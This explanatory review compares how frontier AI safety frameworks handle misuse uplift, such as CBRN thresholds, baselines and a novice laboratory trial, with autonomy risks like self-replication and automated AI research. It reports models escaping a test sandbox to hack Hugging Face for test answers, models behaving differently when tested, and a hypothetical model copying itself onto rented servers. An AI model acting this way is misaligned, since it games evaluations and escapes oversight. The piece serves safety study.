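# How frontier AI risk frameworks separate autonomy risk from misuse uplift

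## What frontier AI safety frameworks are and how their risk categories work

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that develops advanced AI states which catastrophic risks it tests its models for and what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. "Frontier" refers to general-purpose models at least as capable as the best existing ones. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) defines these frameworks as corporate policies that describe how a company manages risk and justify why its practices keep that risk acceptable.

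Most frameworks deal with misuse, meaning harm that a person intends and uses a model to bring about. The standard example is an attacker who gets a model's help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Developers call the resulting increase in the attacker's ability uplift. Many frameworks also deal with autonomy, a loose word for a model acting over long tasks with little human direction. OpenAI's framework refers to both when it describes dangerous capabilities as things a system might "help someone do" or "do on its own". METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes this description in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Uplift means little without a stated baseline, and autonomy covers several distinct risks.

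### How the frameworks came about

METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. The British government was preparing a summit on AI safety for 1 and 2 November, and its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* records that it encouraged developers to publish their safety policies beforehand. OpenAI's first framework followed in December.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, turned a practice of a few companies into an industry norm. Sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments there, preserved in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a framework "focused on severe risks" before the following summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable unless mitigated, explain how the company chose them, and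 describe what it would do if it reached one. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no measure could keep the risk below the threshold.

The signatories did not agree on a list of risk domains, and the commitments let each company define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use. Governments went slightly further. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, 27 nations agreed to work together on thresholds for severe risks, including AI help with building biological and chemical weapons. But the companies then wrote their own frameworks and chose the risk categories in them.

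By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The list includes ten of the sixteen original Seoul signatories. The six missing are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

Frameworks have also begun to carry legal weight. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53 both refer to them. Stelling and colleagues note that the Californian law allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. OpenAI now also publishes a *Frontier Governance Framework* to show regulators how its practices line up with these rules, and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

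All of these frameworks change often, so a comparison of them needs a date. METR's survey covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but METR's index, *Published company policies*, now lists version 3.4. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its framework too, because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that the company had largely drafted in 2023.

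### Which risks qualify

AI companies manage many risks outside their frameworks, from biased outputs to copyright. The fullest public account of what belongs inside comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members in mid-2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives four features:

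- The model adds risk beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already make possible.
- The harm would be severe and large in scale, on the order of many casualties or tens of billions of dollars.
- A credible pathway leads to the harm, even if the harm is unlikely.
- The harm could be instantaneous or irreversible, so that there may be no time to react once it starts.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies a similar test with five criteria: a risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Four of these closely match the Forum's features, but "measurable" has no counterpart, so a danger that nobody yet knows how to test for could meet all of the Forum's conditions and still fail OpenAI's. This matters for autonomy risk because the Forum describes threats from autonomous behaviour as entirely novel and without established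 methods of assessment.

In practice the lists overlap a good deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, finds that most frameworks focus on CBRN threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour. A minority also cover risks such as unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation. During 2025 several developers added sections on harmful manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and autonomous replication (a model acquiring resources and running copies of itself without human help).

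The Forum names the same three shared domains, but it says only that every member covers at least two of them, so a company can leave out autonomy and still count as part of the consensus. Meta's framework, for example, covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. METR's survey suggests that the agreement on autonomy is partly a shared label for different threats. The autonomy-related threat it finds most often is automated AI research and development, where models do the work of AI researchers. Only some policies include autonomous replication.

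### From threat model to decision

A developer's obligations under a framework come from a threat model, a capability threshold, an evaluation, a safeguard and a decision, each linked to the next. Naming a risk in the framework obliges the developer to do little by itself.

A **threat model** is a worked-out account of how a harm would happen: who acts, with what resources, through which steps, and where an AI model would make the difference. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some analysts start with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that causes a financial crash, and ask what a model could contribute to it. Others start from what models can do and work forward to possible harms. Analysts also consult specialists, run tabletop exercises and study earlier technologies. The method comes from cybersecurity and national security, and the Forum defines it in terms of how "threat actors"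 might use AI. It therefore fits misuse very well, but fits less well where there is no attacker whose skills and budget an analyst could describe, although the Forum does allow for models that lead to harm inadvertently.

The developer uses the threat model to set a **capability threshold**, the level of ability at which the harm becomes a serious prospect. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets each at the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path.

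A capability threshold is an indirect measure of risk. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) contrast it with a risk threshold, which states directly how much risk is too much. For example, a risk threshold might require that a model not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds the more principled of the two. Developers rarely use numerical risk thresholds, which the Forum attributes to AI having few historical failure rates of the kind nuclear engineers use to calculate risk. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, all but those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA.

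A model's capability is what it can do when testers try hard to draw the ability out, while its propensity is what it tends to do when nobody is pushing it. Capability is almost enough to assess misuse risk, because the attacker supplies the intention. The risk from what a model might do unprompted also depends on its propensity, which a threshold based on capability alone leaves out. The European code of practice requires companies to define their risk tiers by capabilities and allows them to add propensities.

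Next, the developer tests whether the model has reached the threshold. The tests include standard question sets, trials in which novices attempt a task with the model's help, and red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries. None of these is conclusive. Bengio and colleagues point out that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, and that a red team's failure to find a problem does not show that the risk is low.

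Results are therefore often ambiguous, and developers have begun acting on them anyway. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had not yet classified the model at that level, but it tightened security and paused activities involving Astra that did not meet the stricter rules.

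A **safeguard** is any measure that reduces the risk from a model that has or may have a dangerous ability. Stelling and colleagues separate containment measures from deployment measures. Containment means information security, which stops outsiders from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and stops the model from copying them out itself. Deployment measures, such as input and output filters and user monitoring, counter misuse. If neither is enough, the developer needs positive evidence that the model is safe. For loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, modify or shut down a model, the same study found mitigations "vastly underdeveloped", with companies mostly describing research they intend to do.

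**Decision.** Finally, someone has to judge whether the safeguards have reduced the risk enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model at the High level until they have, and a model at the Critical level must have safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the outcome.

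This last link is the loosest. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight, but the wording leaves companies considerable discretion. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. They particularly object to phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" in provisions on steps as serious as a pause. They also note that they graded companies' written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. In the more recent *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, credits the leading developers with fuller frameworks but still finds that some lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits or clarity about who decides. Several frameworks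 also contain an escape clause. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, may reconsider their safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without comparable ones, provided their own remain stricter than the competitor's.

The word "deploy" can also refer to internal deployment, in which a company's own staff use a model for practical work before its public release, or without it ever being released. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) treats this as a separate step between research and public release, with a safety review before a model can advance. Safeguards required only at public release would have come too late for an incident that July. As Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* recounts, OpenAI models without their usual guardrails, one of them unreleased, escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging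 Face, another AI company, which held the answers to the test.

### One model, two risks

A hypothetical case shows why it matters whether a risk has a threshold. Suppose a developer has just trained a model called Larch and uses a framework with the structure OpenAI adopted in 2025. Biological weapons are a tracked category, which means they have thresholds and required safeguards. Autonomous replication is a research category, which means it could pose severe risks but does not yet meet the criteria for tracking, and the developer is still working out threat models and tests for it.

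In biology, the threat model describes someone with an undergraduate science degree who wants to produce a known pathogen but gets stuck on the laboratory work. A model crosses the threshold if it would give such a person meaningful help. Testers set two groups of volunteers to work on harmless stand-in tasks, one with Larch and the other with only the internet, and the Larch group gets noticeably further. The testers cannot rule out that Larch has crossed the threshold, so the framework requires tighter security for its weights and a filter on dangerous biology questions. The safety panel asks a red team to attack the filter, and the red team gets through. The company had decided before Larch existed that such a failure would delay a release, so the release slips by two months while engineers repair the filter.

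In the same weeks, another team gives Larch a funded cloud account and an open-ended task. In four out of ten runs, Larch rents a server and starts a working copy of itself there. The finding is alarming, but the framework has no threshold for this behavior, so the result triggers no new safeguards and the release date doesn't change. The biology safeguards happen to help a little, because tighter security makes the weights harder to copy out, but filtering questions about pathogens doesn't stop Larch from renting servers.

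Management could still hold Larch back. Companies do act on dangers that no test has flagged. OpenAI, for example, restructured its research systems after the Hugging Face break-in to train frontier models without live internet access. But someone inside the company would have to make the case for a delay from scratch, possibly with a launch date already announced. Autonomous replication at least has a place in this framework and a team working on it. Dangers that no one has named yet are less likely to be addressed, since Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for them.

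## Uplift: what a human attacker gains from a model

Uplift is the difference between what a person could do with a model and what the same person could do without it. Readers can check a claim about uplift only if it specifies an actor (for example, someone with a basic science education), a harmful task, a baseline (the tools this person would otherwise use) and a gain (how much better the person does with the model).

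The gain might be time or money saved, or a higher chance of success. For success, the simplest measure is the difference between two probabilities:

**U = P(success with model) − P(success with baseline tools)**

Some writers use "uplift" more loosely. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, defines capability uplift as AI systems' ability to perform complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise. Under that definition, a model could have uplift even if no person gained anything from it, which blurs the line between misuse and autonomy. The frameworks mostly use the narrower sense, in which uplift is what a person gains from using the model.

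U is not yet a measure of harm. A rough estimate of harm also needs the number of people who try and the damage each success does:

**Added expected harm = attempts × U × harm per success**

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 groups attempt an attack over some period, and 1% would succeed with baseline tools and 3% with a model's help. U is then 0.02. If each success kills 1,000 people, the model adds 100 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 2,000 expected deaths.

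This formula holds the number of attempts and the deaths per successful attack fixed, but a model might change both. Easier attacks could tempt more people to try. If the model raised attempts from 100 to 150, expected deaths would go from 1,000 without it to 4,500 with it, an increase of 3,500 instead of 2,000. A model could also make each successful attack deadlier.

Attacks also have many steps, and help with a few of them can multiply the chance of success while leaving it low. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera points out that seven steps with a 50% chance each give less than a 1% chance of completing all seven, and she concludes that help with some steps leaves the overall odds extremely low. If a model raises three of the seven steps to 80%, the overall chance goes from about 0.8% to 3.2%. That is still low, but it is four times as high as before,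 and the increase is slightly more than the two percentage points in the example above. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many people try and how much harm a success does. It also matters whether a study reports a ratio or a difference, since a fourfold rise from 0.8% adds 2.4 points and a fourfold rise from 20% adds 60.

### Whom the thresholds are about

Companies build their CBRN thresholds around different parts of this calculation. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version) comes closest to using all of it. A model reaches "CBRN uplift level 1" if, in the company's reference scenarios, it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". To apply this threshold, Google must judge how many people would attempt an attack and how much harm would result, as well as what the model can do. The April version also introduced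 a lower "tracked" level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. At both levels Google assesses the remaining risk before an external release, and at the higher level it adds a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

OpenAI looks mainly at uplift. Tier 2 in its *Frontier Governance Framework* has the same wording as the "High" threshold in the *Preparedness Framework* and includes no estimate of how many novices would want to build a weapon.

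The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also dates from April 2026 and now covers loss of control as well. The framework starts from outcomes Meta wants to prevent. For each outcome, Meta describes scenarios that could produce it, then assesses whether a model would "substantially contribute" to any of them. In one scenario, attackers use a model to increase the impact of an otherwise weak attack, so Meta does allow for a model changing how much harm each successful attack does.

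| Threshold or outcome | Actor | Harm | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Low to medium resourced | Additional expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI |
| Google, tracked level | Low to medium resourced | Attacks with significant but not severe harm | No generative AI |
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
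| OpenAI, Tier 3 | Experts | A highly dangerous novel threat | None stated |
| Meta, outcome CB 1 | Low and moderate skill | Known medium-impact weapons | No general-purpose AI |
| Meta, outcome CB 2 | High skill | High-impact weapons equivalent to known agents | No general-purpose AI |
| Meta, outcome CB 3 | High skill | High-impact biological weapons with novel capabilities | No general-purpose AI |

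OpenAI's Tier 3 has an alternative condition about work without human intervention, which belongs under autonomy. OpenAI's and Meta's versions of these thresholds don't cover nuclear and radiological weapons, but Google's domain does.

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, compares the frameworks of six member companies and finds slight variations on one core threshold: whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The companies fully agreed only on the importance of measuring uplift for low-skilled actors, though several had further thresholds for experts.

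A model's risk rating can depend heavily on whom it helps. In the Forum's table, Microsoft rates a model "Medium" if it gives some help to an expert developing a known CBRN threat, "High" if it gives meaningful help with such a threat to someone with a general science education, and "Critical" if it significantly lowers the barriers to one for a low-skilled person. This ordering makes sense if the concern is how many people might attempt an attack, because far more people lack a relevant doctorate than have one. However, novices do not necessarily gain the most from a given model, because an expert can spot a wrong answer and use the rest, while a novice may follow the wrong answer for weeks.

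The thresholds are vague about how large the gain must be. The Forum notes that all of them qualify uplift with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", so developers must use their own judgment. Meta does define its term, but only by saying that a model substantially contributes to an outcome when it is "a material factor" in it. Even so, this standard should catch more models than Meta's earlier one, which was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. The earlier wording suggests that the attacker would have almost no chance without the model, whereas a model can contribute substantially to something that was already possible.

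The Forum also cautions that information alone may not be enough to make a weapon, since an attacker still needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. It recommends using the threshold mainly to decide whether a model needs further assessment or safeguards. Crossing it does not mean an attack has become likely.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Suppose 5% of novices can complete a harmless stand-in task with the tools of 2021, 15% can do it with AI models already on the market, and 18% can do it with a new model. The new model's uplift is 13 percentage points measured against the 2021 tools, but 3 points measured against existing models. A company that regards 10 points as significant would restrict the model if it used the 2021 baseline and release it freely if it used existing models as the baseline, even though the test results are the same.

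The gap widens over time. If the next two models bring the figure to 21% and then 24%, each is only 3 points better than the one before, so a company that always compares with the latest tools never reaches its threshold. By then, novices are almost five times as likely to succeed as they were in 2021. The Forum calls this the "shifting goalpost" problem and cites it as a reason to fix the baseline at a particular year. OpenAI chose 2021, and Anthropic's policy at the time of the Forum's comparison used the online resources of 2023. Amazon used a moving baseline, comparing its models with other publicly available research or tools.

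But a moving baseline has some merit, because withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally capable one is already free to download. The Forum worries that a baseline fixed to a particular year may become too inflexible as the surrounding risks change, and it leaves the choice open.

Google addresses this by using the two comparisons at different stages. It measures capability against a world without generative AI. When deciding whether to release a model that has reached a threshold, however, it may consider what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. This approach at least keeps the dangerous capability on record. But every company can reason the same way about the others' models, so the total risk can grow while each release appears to add little.

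Meta also has two baselines, but they are harder to reconcile. Its framework covers an outcome only if nobody could cause it with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". But Meta's definition of an uplift study lets the control group use textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". A study with that control group could show no uplift from a model that would greatly help someone who had only textbooks.

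### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

Most evidence on biological uplift comes from written questions and planning exercises. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) instead reports an eight-week trial in a real laboratory, with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. The researchers describe it as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind. The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and safety training, but no protocols or technical help.

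The team randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could contribute rather than how well the companies had restricted them. Before the trial, all participants received four hours of training in using such models. The team registered its main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the three companies, helped fund the trial and could advise on its design, but had no authority over it.

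The main outcome was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). U in the formula was therefore −1.4 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily produce.

That headline result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish. So few finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

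Other results suggest a modest benefit. The model group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. The clearest case was cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the model group completed the step.

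After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval, which should contain the true value with 95% probability if the model is sound, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. AI access may therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, but it probably didn't triple it. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If AI access multiplied the internet-only group's 6.6% success rate by 1.32, the uplift would be about 2 percentage points, with a range from −2 to +9. Because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered.

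Tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people pick up by watching and practising, may partly explain why models that outscore experts on biology tests helped so little. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The models also made mistakes. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND later reviewed the participants' transcripts. They found frequent incorrect advice and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire.

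How long the result will hold depends on why the novices failed. If the only reason was that nobody can learn to handle cells from a chat window, better models would change little. But if wrong advice was part of the problem, more accurate models could raise the success rate without any change in the laboratory. The models in the trial are now old. Participants began in June 2025 with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and others of that generation, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in the last few weeks of the trial. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be appropriate as an estimate of worst-case risk.

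The setting was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, join the tasks into one continuous project or hide what they were doing. But they had only 156 hours, in 39 four-hour sessions, and could not study at home, whereas Anthropic's 2025 threshold assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year. The "internet only" group was somewhat artificial too, because few people now use the internet without AI tools. The team had to block these tools throughout the network, including the AI summaries in search engines.

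### What other trials add

Computer-based studies find much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices worked through eight sets of biosecurity-relevant problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The assisted novices outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

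The contrast with the laboratory trial seems more likely to come from the kind of task than from better models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies since 2023, lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4 among the models in this study. The two trials therefore used models of much the same generation, so better models probably don't explain the contrast. However, accuracy on a set of questions and completion of laboratory work are different measures.

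Novices also failed to get the models' full benefit. On a test of virology troubleshooting, Hindustan Times reports average scores of 22% for experts, 28% for novices with AI help, and 55% to 61% for recent models answering alone. Uplift could therefore increase even if the models' knowledge stayed the same, because people may learn to use the models better or the models may become easier to use.

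The smaller studies are inconclusive. According to the same comparison of studies, a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts found no significant uplift, and a 2025 laboratory trial by the company with eight people found no evidence of any. A later controlled trial reported that participants did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as well with Claude Sonnet 4. In a pilot laboratory trial with ten people, the group with AI tended to do better, but the trial was too small to support a conclusion. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using models released in 2026.

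During 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold without direct evidence that they had. This is reasonable given how wide the intervals around uplift estimates are, but it means a company's decision to apply a safeguard is not itself evidence that it has measured any uplift.

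### The person in the formula

Uplift requires someone who means harm. If nobody attempts an attack, the added expected harm in the formula is zero, however capable the model is. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes David Manheim, founder of an organisation that works on long-term risks, as saying that bioattacks are so rare because "most people don't want to do terrorism". The few who do seldom have the necessary biological expertise and resources, and the fear is that AI will supply the expertise.

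Such a person also needs access to the model, and the standard safeguards against misuse work by denying or limiting it. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and filter whatever gets past the training. But in Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Meta's example of an acceptable standard for external release is safe responses to at least 80% of prompts on one biological benchmark, and to at least 40% when testers use typical methods of getting around the refusals. An attacker who knows those methods could then get unsafe answers up to 60% of the time, though Meta may set a stricter standard for riskier models.

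Developers can also check users, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same question. Google lists user verification and account moderation among its possible safeguards, and Meta sees benefits in giving trusted scientists access with fewer restrictions.

None of this helps if the attacker has the weights, because someone who can modify a model can remove its refusals and run it without an account. Developers therefore protect the weights too, and the level of protection again depends on which attackers they have in mind. For models at its CBRN threshold, Google recommends security against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It does not recommend stronger security partly because the actors who would gain the most from the model have low to medium resources and are unlikely to manage a more sophisticated theft.

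The same reasoning determines when the safeguards apply. For misuse, Google only requires the remaining deployment risk to be acceptable when it releases a model outside the company. It considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient for its own employees. For risks from automated AI research and misalignment, which need not come from the user, the requirement also covers high-risk use inside Google.

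## Autonomy: four different risks under one name

Researchers and companies use "autonomy risk" for four different things: a model completing long tasks unaided, a model replicating itself, models automating AI research, and people losing control of a model. None of these requires a person who intends harm, but they have little else in common. Any of them can occur without the others, so a company that has tested for one has not tested for the rest.

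### Completing long tasks unaided

In its most ordinary sense, autonomy is the ability to finish a long task without human intervention. Suppose a model spends a night moving a company's payroll onto new software, a job that would take a programmer a week, then hands over the result and stops. It has not copied itself or done AI research, and the staff could have halted it at any point.

The ability to carry out long tasks is not dangerous in itself, and customers pay for it. It could lead to catastrophe if someone had a model carry out an entire attack instead of asking it for advice on each step. A model running something important overnight could also make an early mistake and build on it for hours. The ability matters for the other senses of autonomy too, since replicating, doing research or resisting control would usually take many steps.

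The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR first estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task in a large set, mostly by paying professionals to do them. It then runs a model on every task several times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures difficulty, and that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can work alone for two hours. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

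On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. These are some of the results:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
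|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, so the exact figures are out of date, but the horizon has clearly grown. It had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and about every 89 days since 2024. The 89-day figure depends partly on the choice of tasks, since the older task set gives 109 days for the same period.

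By then the measure had few hard tasks left. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model passes nearly every task in a set, nobody can tell how much harder a task it could manage.

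METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand but fit the earlier trend.

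Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the measure greatly overstates what models can do in practice. He cites internal OpenAI and Google data that show far shorter horizons on real work. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. He attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, while real jobs are messier. METR accepts much of this, and reports that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

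How much the criticism matters for safety depends on the harmful task. Much office work has no clear end point, but renting a server and starting a program on it does. A benchmark of clearly defined tasks may therefore overstate a model's usefulness to an employer and still be a fair guide to some of what evaluators worry about.

### Autonomous replication

In July 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed testing whether AI systems could survive and multiply on their own. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, called the ability "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system had it to the extent that it could do all of the following without help:

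- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime
- use money or other resources to get more computing power
- install itself on new systems and improve itself
- recognise when a strategy is failing and try another.

The researchers deliberately left escaping from the developer off the list. They wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone had leaked or stolen the weights, when the model would have no need to escape.

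Replication was proposed as a threshold because it changes what an evaluator has to consider. While a developer controls every copy of a model, the evaluator can ask what those copies could do under supervision. If the model can spread by itself, the evaluator has to allow for years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. The copies could spend their money on growth, train better successors or improve their skills in an area such as bioweapons design. They might not need advanced skills, since ransomware or blackmail could do serious damage at that scale.

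Growth of this kind depends on money as much as on copying. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each copy costs $50 a day to run and earns $55. If the copies spend all their income on servers, the population grows by 10% a day, and a single copy becomes more than 1,000 within eleven weeks. If each copy earns only $45, the population dies out. If hosting companies removed 10% of the copies every day, even the profitable population would shrink by 1% a day, so defenders would not need to find every copy at once.

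Replication can occur without the other kinds of autonomy. For example, a small model could do odd jobs online, none longer than twenty minutes, and use the income to rent servers and install copies of itself with a short routine, even if it couldn't manage a long task and contributed nothing to AI research. Its owner could still hold the password to every account and switch off the copies whenever she liked.

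This example also shows that replication does not rule out a human attacker, because the owner could use the copies for fraud. Kinniment and colleagues wrote in 2023 that replication could amplify both systems that people deploy to cause harm and systems that cause harm by themselves. In 2024 METR returned to the idea with a threat model called "rogue replication", which concerns copies that no human directs.

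The 2023 results are now dated. The team built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude models and gave each 12 tasks, all easier than replicating in the real world. All four agents found a password in a file system, and some made a phone call or looked up facts online. None completed any of the eight harder tasks, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet or writing a new AI agent. One agent, told to obtain a consenting student's login details by email, researched a different person with the same name, built an unconvincing copy of the university's login page and then got stuck in a loop. Agents sometimes failed because they shut down their own process.

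Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were far from the threshold, but would not say the same of the next generation of models. Companies adapted the idea to their own concerns. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) quotes Anthropic's variant, which put more weight on exploiting security flaws, deceiving people and surviving if no human intervened to stop the model.

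Models have since become much better at the component skills of self-replication. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations in RepliBench, the institute's test set for self-replication. They cover obtaining model weights, obtaining computing power, copying a model onto it and keeping the copy running. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

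That does not mean a model would succeed at replication 60% of the time, because the tasks are simplified and a real attempt would have to string them together without anyone noticing. A model with a 60% chance at each of four independent stages would complete all four only about 13% of the time. The institute also found that the best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install and maintain copies, and it judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions. But a model that fails unnoticed can try again. The results cover models released up to October 2025, so they are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do.

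### Automated AI research and development

Models automate AI research to the extent that they do the work of AI researchers, so that development speeds up or eventually runs without human researchers. Short tasks can be enough to speed it up. For example, a model could write short pieces of code that make training chips run more efficiently. Each piece would take an expert half an hour to write, and engineers would check every one before using it, but together they would double the training that a company gets from the same chips. Development would speed up even though the model never copied itself and the engineers never lost control.

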